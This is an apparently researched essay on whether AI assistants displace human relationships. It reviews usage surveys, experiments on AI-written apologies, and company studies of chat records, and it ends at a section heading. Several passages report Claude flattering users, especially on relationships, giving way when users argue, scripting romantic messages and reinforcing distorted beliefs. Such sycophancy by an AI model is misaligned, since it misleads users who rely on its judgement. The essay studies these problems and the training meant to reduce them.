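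The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of requests. A student who hands over an exercise gets less practice, whether or not a classmate would have helped, so the assistant seems to replace the student's own effort more than it replaces company. Flight searches probably replaced a travel website, since few people still call a travel agent. A restaurant booking might have replaced a one-minute phone call. The messages are the most likely to have affected a personal relationship, but they were rare.

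They may be less rare now. Comet was new, its agent was weaker than current ones, and its users were unusual. People who had it from the first day made nine times as many agent requests per person as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October, and workers in digital technology made about 30% of all requests. Yang and colleagues also warn that their software sometimes misclassified requests. Perplexity's follow-up, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), compares the company's search product with a newer agent, but it focuses on knowledge work and offers little evidence about errands or messages to friends.

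### Messages to friends and partners

Users don't need an agent to send an AI-written message, because any chatbot can draft one for them to copy. The Comet figures therefore leave out most delegation of this kind. It deserves more attention than its share of requests suggests because, unlike booking a flight, apologizing to a friend is part of the friendship.

Bill Gates wrote in 2023 that people show they care by remembering a friend's birthday. He asked whether the flowers would mean as much if the friend knew that an agent had probably given the reminder and sent them (quoted in Belshaw, *Bill Gates on why AI agents are better than Clippy*).

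Two experiments in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Participants imagined organising neighbourhood events with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Half also saw a label saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". Earlier research had found that people think less warmly of someone who uses AI for greetings, thanks or condolences. Khadpe and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because using AI makes John look cold or just makes his message weaker evidence of what he is like.

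In the first experiment, 119 people read an apology or a message blaming them for a failed event. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers then calculated a score for each message:

Score = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

For example, ratings of 6 and 2 give 0.75, and a score of 0.5 means the message gives no information about which kind of person sent it. The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but that change was small enough to be due to chance. With the label, readers learned essentially nothing about John's warmth from either message.

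The second experiment had 280 participants, added messages of thanks and bragging, and asked directly how warm John seemed, from 1 to 7. The label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he said thank you, and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. These are large drops, of about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. When he bragged or blamed, his rating was slightly higher with the label, but the differences could easily be chance. If people simply disliked the use of AI, his rating should have fallen there too, though with about 35 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a small drop.

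Participants who saw the label were fairly charitable about John's use of AI. Of the 145 reasons counted in their explanations, about half were that he needed help finding the words, 11 were that he was lazy, and only 9 were that he had no regard for the recipient. They did think he was less competent, whatever kind of message he had sent.

ChatGPT had written all of the messages, including those without a label, so John's apology scored lower with the label (4.75) than without it (5.83) only because people knew AI had written it. Someone who doesn't disclose using AI can expect full credit for a warm message, at least until the recipient becomes suspicious. Earlier research that Khadpe and colleagues discuss found that people judged others less warm for greetings they only suspected AI had written. As more people use AI for their apologies, those who write their own may get less credit too.

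The same dulling effect could be useful for unpleasant messages. Khadpe and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a conversation went badly, people held the sender less responsible if they knew AI had been involved. A complaint about the washing-up might do less harm if both flatmates can blame ChatGPT for some of the wording.

However, John was imaginary, and his readers had no history with him. The experiments also compared an AI-assisted apology with one he had apparently written himself. They did not compare it with no apology at all, which is the relevant comparison for a man who would otherwise never apologise. John's labelled thanks and apologies still earned higher ratings than his bragging and blaming.

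People who know the sender can be more generous about AI help. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others. A few thought it insincere when someone did the same with them, and one called it "a perfunctory act", but most took it as a sign of effort. One woman, given the name Kelly in the paper, discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her, and "almost wanted to cry" because her mother was trying so hard to get closer. The interviewees had reason to be lenient about a habit they shared, so a wider group might be harsher.

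*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examined online posts and advice columns about romantic messages that people had drafted with AI. Many senders had not told their partners. When they had, some partners were glad that the sender wanted to get the message right, and others felt betrayed. Their reactions appeared to depend on whether they saw the AI's help as care or as a way of handing off something the sender should have said personally. Posts and advice columns overrepresent relationships in trouble, so they cannot show how often using AI for these messages goes badly.

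A recipient cannot easily tell from a message alone how much of the thinking the sender did. Kelly's mother asked for advice because she wanted to understand her daughter. Someone else might paste in the first draft without reading it, and the two texts could be equally kind. The experiments with John tested only a label on a single message, and a label like that doesn't give this information.

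## What surveys say about advice, support and company

People who confide in an assistant may never have that conversation with a friend, whereas people who have it draft an apology still have to face the friend who receives it. Estimates of how many people use AI for support or company range from 4% to 59%, depending mostly on what researchers asked and whom.

In a Pew survey of US adults from February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over. A separate Pew survey of US teenagers, published in the same month, found that 12%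 used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Other researchers got higher numbers. In May 2026, Elon University in North Carolina screened 4,031 adult internet users and then questioned 1,000 who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes (*Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,028 British adults about their habits before a trial began. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. The polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported the results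 in November 2026.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Time frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Companionship | "Ever use" | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Emotional support or advice | "Ever use" | 10% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, including entertainment | Past six months | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | Past year | 33% |
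| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same | Daily | 4% |
| Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | Have used | 33% |
| Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Asking for advice | Have used | 68% |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | France | Emotional support and mental wellbeing | Have used | 20% |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | UK | The same | Have used | 59% |

### How 27% can mean the same as 10%

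Elon's figure of 27% is much higher than Pew's 10% and 4%, although the surveys took place three months apart in the same country. The main reason is that Elon's figure includes everyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose, chosen by 66% of this group in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), was to amuse or entertain themselves. Pew asked about fun separately, and 25% of adults said they used chatbots for it. If Pew had counted fun as a personal use, its figure would have been at least 25%.

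Elon's figure also varied with age more like Pew's figure for fun than its figure for emotional support or advice. Elon's figure was 36% for adults under 30 and 38% for those aged 30 to 49. Between the same groups, Pew's figure for fun rose from 33% to 36%, while its figure for emotional support or advice fell from 20% to 13%.

Elon also reported how many of the group chose each purpose, so multiplying by 27% gives a share of all adult internet users:

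Advice on personal matters: 38% × 27% ≈ 10%

Companionship when lonely: 20% × 27% ≈ 5%

Pew's figures were 10% for "emotional support or advice" and 4% for companionship. The match on advice is partly luck, because Pew's item might also cover discussing feelings, which was a separate item in Elon's survey that 32% of the group chose. Depending on how many people chose both Elon items, the comparable figure could be anywhere from 10% to 19%. The match on companionship is more convincing. In the seven-country study, 29% of everyone surveyed had used AI for emotional support, and 17.6% of those users had sought companionship to combat loneliness, which is again about 5% of the whole sample.

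Small changes in wording affect survey results even when the same people answer. In the Elon group, 20% had used AI for companionship when lonely, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Part of the difference is probably due to people who tend to agree with any survey statement. The statement is also milder, since someone who chats to an assistant for company while cooking might agree with it without considering themselves lonely.

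"Advice" is just as ambiguous. Gallup found that 68% of young people had asked AI for advice, over three times Pew's figure for American adults under 30, but the two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to deal with a landlord has asked for advice, but might well say no to a question about "emotional support or advice". Such requests are still relevant to whether AI replaces people, because a tactful friend could have helped with the landlord.

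### How often, and who answers

A third of Kirk's British sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had used general-purpose AI (68%), and only 5% had used products designed for companionship, so a study limited to companion apps would miss most of this behaviour.

Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults in May, found a similar drop. Although 35% had tried a companion app, which is more than the title suggests, 10% had done so just once and only 8% called themselves frequent users. Even 8% seems high given Pew's finding that 3% of adults use Character.ai, one of the best-known of these apps. Some of Verasight's respondents probably counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

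Figures for teenagers vary for the same reasons. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That is six times the share who told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but the 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion once, briefly and for fun. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 36% of American teenagers, 46% of Brazilian and 20% of French use chatbots daily for any purpose.

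How researchers recruit people also affects the results. Pew uses a probability panel, meaning that it picks people at random and invites them to join. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes another such panel, whose organisers draw households at random, with a known chance of picking each one, then contact them by post, email, telephone and in person. The panel can therefore include people who would never look for surveys online.

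People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, usually online and often for small payments. Researchers can match or weight the sample to the census, as Elon's pollster YouGov did, to get the right mix of ages, races and education. These adjustments cannot correct for differences within each group between people who join panels and people who don't. If 60-year-olds who answer online surveys use chatbots more than other 60-year-olds, the survey will overstate chatbot use in that age group even if it includes the right number of them.

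Careless answers also distort survey results, particularly for rare behaviour. Suppose 4% of people really use AI for companionship, and one respondent in twenty picks "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will show about 6% (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50%), roughly one and a half times the true figure. The same carelessness would not change the estimate for something half the population does. Amat-Lefort and colleagues discarded about one in eight of their responses because of suspected bots, duplicates, failed attention checks and similar problems, but such checks don't catch every careless respondent.

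Amat-Lefort and colleagues' figure of 59% for the UK comes from 312 people. Sampling error could move it five or six points either way, far too little to bring it down to Kirk's 33%. Kirk's participants had agreed to spend time talking to an AI, so if anything they should have been keener than average. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that British people may turn to AI because therapy carries more stigma there and the National Health Service has long waiting times. But their British respondents were also mostly young, highly educated and well-off, and such people used AI for support more in the study as a whole.

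Recruitment may have distorted the comparison between countries. Every country has between 184 and 200 users of AI for support, but the number of non-users ranges from 128 in the UK to 750 in France. The researchers had a quota of 200 people per country, and they seem to have applied it to users. Each country's percentage of users would then depend on how many non-users the panel company happened to recruit. The ranking of countries is therefore weak evidence about national character.

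The definition was also broad. Before answering, people read that emotional support and mental wellbeing meant using AI to manage stress, process emotions or reflect on themselves. The researchers later invited users to paste in their most recent message seeking support, and 731 responded. Only 267 of the messages were about wellbeing or relationships. Another 213 were refusals, filler text or similar, and the rest, about half of the usable messages, were about physical health, productivity or general knowledge. Of the 267, 55% were about general stress and anxiety and only 5% about loneliness, according to the project's website, *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026).

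Surveys provide reasonably good evidence that around 4% or 5% of American adults use AI assistants for company. Use for support and advice is more common, at perhaps 10% to 20%. Much higher estimates seem to come from using a looser definition, asking about a longer period or surveying an unusual sample. These percentages still represent large numbers of people, and use is higher among the young.

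### Why people choose an assistant

Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked respondents who used AI for support to rate its benefits from 1 to 5. Round-the-clock availability scored highest at 4.26, followed by low cost at 4.12 and being able to express feelings without fear of judgement at 4.10. Users rated a list the researchers had drawn up, so the scores are better evidence of what they like about AI than of why they didn't turn to a particular friend.

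The reasons also give different clues about whom users would otherwise have turned to. Low cost is an advantage over a therapist but not over a friend, while availability could be an advantage over either. Freedom from judgement matters most when the alternative is someone whose opinion the user cares about, often someone close to them.

Written answers to the Elon survey show how much these cases differ. One person can cry to AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family", which replaces human support, although the husband might have been willing to listen. Another used ChatGPT to discuss arguments with a boyfriend about how often to have sex, a subject the person never mentions to friends, so it probably didn't replace a conversation with them. A grandparent asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson, and a useful answer would have helped the two of them talk.

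In the same survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. If they are right about that, these conversations did not replace ones with friends. But a few respondents wrote that they had told AI about suicidal thoughts. One hid the extent of these thoughts from loved ones to avoid worrying them, and from a therapist for fear of being forced into inpatient treatment. People can confide in an assistant without consequences, but then nobody who could come to help knows that anything is wrong.

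Some respondents had nobody to turn to. One wrote that they relied on AI for social needs because poor health had left them very isolated. Such people may not be typical, though. In the seven-country study, people who used AI for support were more likely than non-users to be married or partnered, so many of them presumably had someone at home they could have asked. They also tended to rate their social standing higher.

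### What the public thinks and what users report

Americans are more likely to think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness or stress. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. On loneliness, 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt, 19% thought they did more to help, and 27% were not sure. Opinion was closer on stress, with 29% expecting harm and 22% help.

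Young adults use chatbots for support the most, but they were also the most critical of them. Of those under 30, 49% thought chatbots did more to hurt lonely people than to help them, and 23% thought the opposite. They may have seen friends come to rely on a chatbot, or just read more about the lawsuits. More Asian Americans expected help (37%) than harm (25%), though Pew interviewed only English speakers in this group.

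Views also differ between countries. In a YouGov survey described in The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions*, 50% of people in Indonesia thought AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing, compared with 20% in the United States and 9% in Britain. If 59% of British people really do use AI for emotional support, many of them must not think AI companions could improve connection and wellbeing.

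People are much less worried when they judge the effect on their own lives. Pew Research Center (2026) asked the 2,605 chatbot users in its February survey whether chatbots helped or hurt their relationships with other people. Most (72%) answered neither, 13% said chatbots helped and 15% said they hurt. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, but 6% thought chatbots hurt a lot and only 3% thought they helped a lot. These results are compatible with the public's pessimism, because most of these users wanted information or help with work, while the June question was about people using chatbots for loneliness.

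Everyone in Elon's survey used AI for personal purposes. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Only 6% said that AI sometimes discouraged them from talking with other people. However, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, equivalent to about 8% of adult internet users, and 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

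Among the young people Gallup surveyed, 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, nearly four in five of those who had used one would still have had a strong in-person friendship. They could still be seeing their friends less than they used to. Young people who had used AI companions also reported more loneliness than those who had not, and Gallup's researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

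Surveys can't settle whether assistants replace time with friends, because respondents can only guess how often they would see their friends without an assistant. Some may also answer inaccurately because they are embarrassed about relying on a chatbot for company.

The worry that people will enjoy their friends less is even harder to study with surveys. Someone who has got used to an assistant's patience and now finds her sister tiring will probably blame her sister rather than the assistant. These surveys also don't include the sister, who might have noticed their calls getting shorter.

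Self-reports are least reliable on whether AI helps people judge well. In the Elon survey, 71% agreed that AI gave them good advice and 59% found it at least moderately helpful in making personal decisions, even though 35% said it at times agreed with them too much. After using it, 73% often or sometimes felt confident. Both good advice and flattery would make people feel confident, and someone who has just been told she was right to leave her job can't easily tell which she got.

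## What conversation records show

A record of that conversation would show what the assistant told her, whether it asked how she planned to pay the rent, and how long it disagreed with her before giving in. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, hold enormous numbers of these records and have published several studies of them. The records don't depend on people's memory or their willingness to admit that they asked a chatbot about their marriage.

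### How companies study chats that nobody reads

Companies have a language model read users' chats for research. Researchers would learn the most by reading the chats themselves, but users would reasonably object. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the company's tool for this, Anthropic Insights. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user at any point. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open-ended ones, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool then drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the remaining descriptions and how many conversations each one covers.

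OpenAI does something similar for Signals, the usage data it has published since February 2026. According to OpenAI's original guide, the company samples 100,000 messages a month and removes identifying details. A model reads each message, along with the ones before it, and gives it one of 24 labels. OpenAI then adds a little random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to identify a particular message.

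Giving each message only one label loses a lot of information. In the guide's examples, "Compose an apology email to my boss" and a birthday note for a girlfriend are labeled as writing, and a salmon recipe is labeled as seeking information. "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do" is labeled as relationships and personal reflection, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" as games and role play. So the relationships label leaves out many requests that a mother or a tactful friend might once have handled.

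Models also make mistakes, which are hard to catch when nobody can check the original chats. When Anthropic tested its tool, about 3% of conversations ended up in a group whose description didn't clearly fit them. That test covered only the topic of a conversation, not judgements about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which are much harder to make.

The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question written by researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. A model required to find a fault in every conversation will find one, however trivial. Anthropic also tells Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly when it names the groups, so Claude can label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The company recommends using multiple-choice questions to measure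 how common something is and treating the descriptions as illustrations.

### A small share of a very large number

The best-known study of ChatGPT records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It classified 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The United Nations University reports that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games or role play. It concludes that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool rather than a friend.

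That conclusion may be right, but 1.9% of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of conversation. Users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day:

2.5 billion messages × 1.9% ≈ 48 million messages a day

If each person who brought up a relationship or a personal worry sent ten messages about it, nearly 5 million people did so each day. Ten is a guess, and at three messages each the number would be about 16 million. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million around then, so even the higher estimate is about one in 44 weekly users on a given day. The share over a whole week would be larger, since different people bring up these topics on different days.

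The share of messages about a topic is also a poor guide to the share of people who send them. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each in a week, and 100 of those messages, or 2%, are about relationships. Everyone might have sent one such message, or two people might have sent nothing else. The 1.9% therefore does not contradict surveys in which 10% or more of adults use chatbots for support or advice, since most people who confide in ChatGPT presumably also use it for other things.

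The most emotional use seems to be concentrated in a few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated checks for emotional content on more than 3 million conversations (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025) and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. An average over all users would hide these people almost completely.

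In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for attachment that came at the expense of users' relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so this is the company estimate that comes closest to measuring displacement. But the software analyzed only the chats, so it probably missed users who had stopped seeing their friends and didn't mention it.

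Personal use of ChatGPT has grown since then. Newsday reports that "self-expression" reached 9% of messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024, which must therefore have been under 4.5%. Comparing the 9% with the earlier 1.9% would overstate the growth, because OpenAI's guide defines self-expression as three labels combined: relationships and personal reflection, games and role play, and greetings and chitchat, which includes messages as short as "Hola".

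If all three parts doubled, relationships and personal reflection would now be around 4% of messages. Most of the growth may instead have been in small talk, perhaps because people who speak to ChatGPT aloud are more likely to say hello. The labels may also have changed, since a separate OpenAI study from June 2026 sorted messages into 53 categories rather than 24.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages by purpose into asking, doing and "expressing", which means stating views or feelings without wanting information or action. This category is easy to confuse with the topic of self-expression. The message from the man with the angry wife is self-expression by topic, but if he wants advice, its purpose is asking, so a count of "expressing" messages would leave it out.

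OpenAI (2026) also excludes users who give their age as under 18 and anyone who has opted out of letting the company train models on their chats. People worry particularly about teenagers, and many of the adults who opt out may discuss private matters. Both exclusions could make personal use look rarer than it is, though nobody outside the company can check by how much.

### Guidance and flattery

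In June 2025 Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need had prompted them, such as a wish for counselling, coaching or company. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The 2.9% is not comparable with OpenAI's 1.9%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages.

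The later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked for people asking what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) as requests for personal guidance. It excluded general questions, so it would count "Should I take this job?" but not "What does a surveyor earn?"

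The rise from 2.9% to 6% is not evidence that personal use doubled, because most of the guidance was not emotional support. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Relationship guidance was therefore about 0.7% of all conversations. More than 6% of users must ask for guidance at some point, however. If the filter kept one conversation per person, someone who asks for guidance in one chat out of twenty had only a 5% chance of being counted.

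Anthropic also measured how often Claude was sycophantic in these conversations. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude would count as sycophantic if it told a user that her partner was "definitely gaslighting" her after hearing only her side, or if it helped someone find romantic meaning in a colleague's ordinary friendliness because he asked.

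Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, a much less common subject. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% ÷ 9% ≈ 33%). Claude was therefore less reliable than usual on a subject that people would often otherwise discuss with someone who knows both parties.

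Anthropic found that users argued with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued and 9% where they did not. But arguing explains very little of the difference in sycophancy between subjects. Six more arguments per hundred conversations, each raising the chance of sycophancy by nine percentage points, would add only about half a point to the rate, while the gap between relationships and the average is 16 points. Unless arguing has a far stronger effect when the subject is a relationship, most of the gap must have another cause. A likely cause is that Claude hears only the user's side of a dispute. She has no document to share that would show her husband's view, as a payslip would show her pay if she asked about money.

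Friends also hear one-sided stories, and many take the storyteller's side. Anthropic had no comparable rate for friends, so the 25% figure doesn't show that Claude flatters people more than a friend would. The grader was itself a Claude model, and the researchers checked only a small subset of its decisions by hand, using chats that users had given them permission to read.

Anthropic used the results to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers collected ways people argued with Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or flooding it with one-sided detail, and invented relationship problems based on them. Claude wrote two answers to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed Anthropic's written principles for the model.

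To test the new models, the researchers had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This test is hard because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

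The new training may not account for all of the improvement, since Anthropic changes many things between models. The test conversations also came from people who had pressed a feedback button, and the researchers chose conversations in which an earlier model had done badly. The result is good evidence that the newer models recover better from a bad start, but it doesn't measure how often they flatter people in ordinary use. Halving the 25% would therefore not give the new rate.

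Some critics expect people who start by using an assistant for tasks to end up confiding in it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan has argued that asking a chatbot to do things gets people used to telling it about their lives. In *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations* (2026), he acknowledges that an Anthropic finding challenges this argument. People who had used Claude for six months or more had 10% fewer personal conversations than newer users. The difference is small, though, and the people who signed up early may always have been more interested in work. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to learn whether they come to confide more.

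### Decisions handed over

How much an assistant's flattery matters depends partly on how much of the deciding people leave to it. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied this in about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own computers and gave the lab only the totals and descriptions. According to Anthropic's summary, over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. People in the study were most likely to bring it to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

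In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. Misunderstandings were common, but they often helped because people had to work out what they really wanted.

This is fairly reassuring about judgement, with some reservations. The lab found that people who direct the work still differ in how much they understand and learn from the result. The father who has an assistant write to his teenage daughter could set the direction every time ("tell her I'm sorry about Saturday, keep it light") and still get no better at talking to her. Claude also decided what counted as "consequential", a kind of judgement that Anthropic's original accuracy test did not cover. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. But people use WildChat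 more casually than Claude, and some of the pilot projects' questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the real data.

The contracts limited what Anthropic could object to, and the outside researchers were free to publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic removed or edited a few descriptions, which covered about 4% of the Stanford conversations.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for conversations in which handing over control might harm the user. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1.5 million conversations from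 one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations.

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two rows list conditions the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely.

| What Claude rated | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | Confirming a user's theory about a plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
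| Potential for distorted value judgements | Ruling on whether the user is a good person | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | Making many of the user's decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | "You understand me better than anyone" | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | Distress when Claude is unavailable | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

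Moderate attachment is the rating most relevant to relationships, because its definition includes substituting Claude for a relationship. But a user with this rating who says that Claude understands her better than anyone may have had nobody who understood her before.

The rates of severe cases are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because these cases are so rare that small rating errors could change the results a lot. If Claude wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severely distorting someone's beliefs, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% that the researchers found. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that measure counts it as agreement when a person rates a conversation moderate and Claude rates it severe. The first screening also wrongly excluded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations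 that should have gone through.

The differences between subjects are large enough to be more convincing. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions (9.5% in Anthropic's summary), compared with less than 1% of those about software development. As in the guidance study, the problems were concentrated in the conversations most like those between friends.

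In one group of these conversations, users went beyond asking for advice and had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, told users to "wait 3-4 hours" before sending, and estimated their chances of success. Users kept coming back to ask what to say next and seemed to send the messages with few or no changes, so the recipients were probably getting to know Claude through its words more than the users.

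Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, that the user had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote or coached, then expressed regret to Claude, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, acted on it by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. These rates are probably too low, since few people who regret a message go back to tell the assistant that drafted it.

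Among chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values, but it stayed high among people who had come to believe something false. Training an assistant purely to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. The share of rated chats with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possibility is that different people began leaving ratings.

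The study doesn't measure the loss of practice that worries many critics. It defines disempowerment by what happens to someone in a particular situation, and it deliberately leaves out lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or live by their values. The father who lets an assistant write to his daughter would not count as disempowered merely because he had not become better at writing to her himself.

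### What the records leave out

A transcript begins after someone has opened the assistant, so it doesn't show what they would have done without it. Two women might ask Claude the same question about whether to lend their brother money. One would otherwise have phoned her best friend, and the other would have lain awake worrying. Claude replaced a conversation with a friend only in the first case, but the two transcripts would be identical. A larger sample of transcripts would not help, because it would lack the same information.

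Requiring Anthropic's tool to guess whom each user would otherwise have asked would not help either, because it would produce an answer for every conversation, whether or not there was any basis for one. The company's guidance gives a similar example, in which Claude decides that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations.

In the guidance study, 22% of users mentioned that they had also looked for support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share must be higher, because users don't have to tell Claude where else they have sought help. The assistant was not the only place these people turned, but a user who mentions a sister may have already asked her and want a second opinion, or may be explaining why they no longer ask her. "Digital sources" could also include other chatbots.

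Others told Claude that they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Claude probably did not replace a lawyer or a doctor for them, though it might still have replaced a relative who knows a bit about immigration law.

Privacy rules limit the records further. Sharma and colleagues could analyse each chat only on its own, so they could not check whether someone who wanted help with one text to a boyfriend in March was asking about every text by June. Companies can follow accounts for longer, as OpenAI did when it counted how many messages people sent six months after signing up. That would reveal growing reliance on an assistant, but not whether the user was seeing less of her friends. She might also use ChatGPT at work and Claude at home, so each company would have only some of her chats.

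Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing users after they receive guidance. Interviews could establish whether the woman lent her brother the money and whether she talked to anyone else first, but she would still have to guess what she would have done without Claude.

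## Studies that follow users over months

Some researchers ask the same people how much they use a chatbot and how lonely they feel, repeat the questions some months later, and look at which answer changed first. This helps to show whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both. Participants don't have to guess what they would have done without a chatbot.

One-off surveys give conflicting results on whether chatbot users are lonelier. In Gallup's survey, young people who had used AI companions were lonelier than those who hadn't. But older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than others, especially if they had little human contact, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that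 the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

### What a second survey adds

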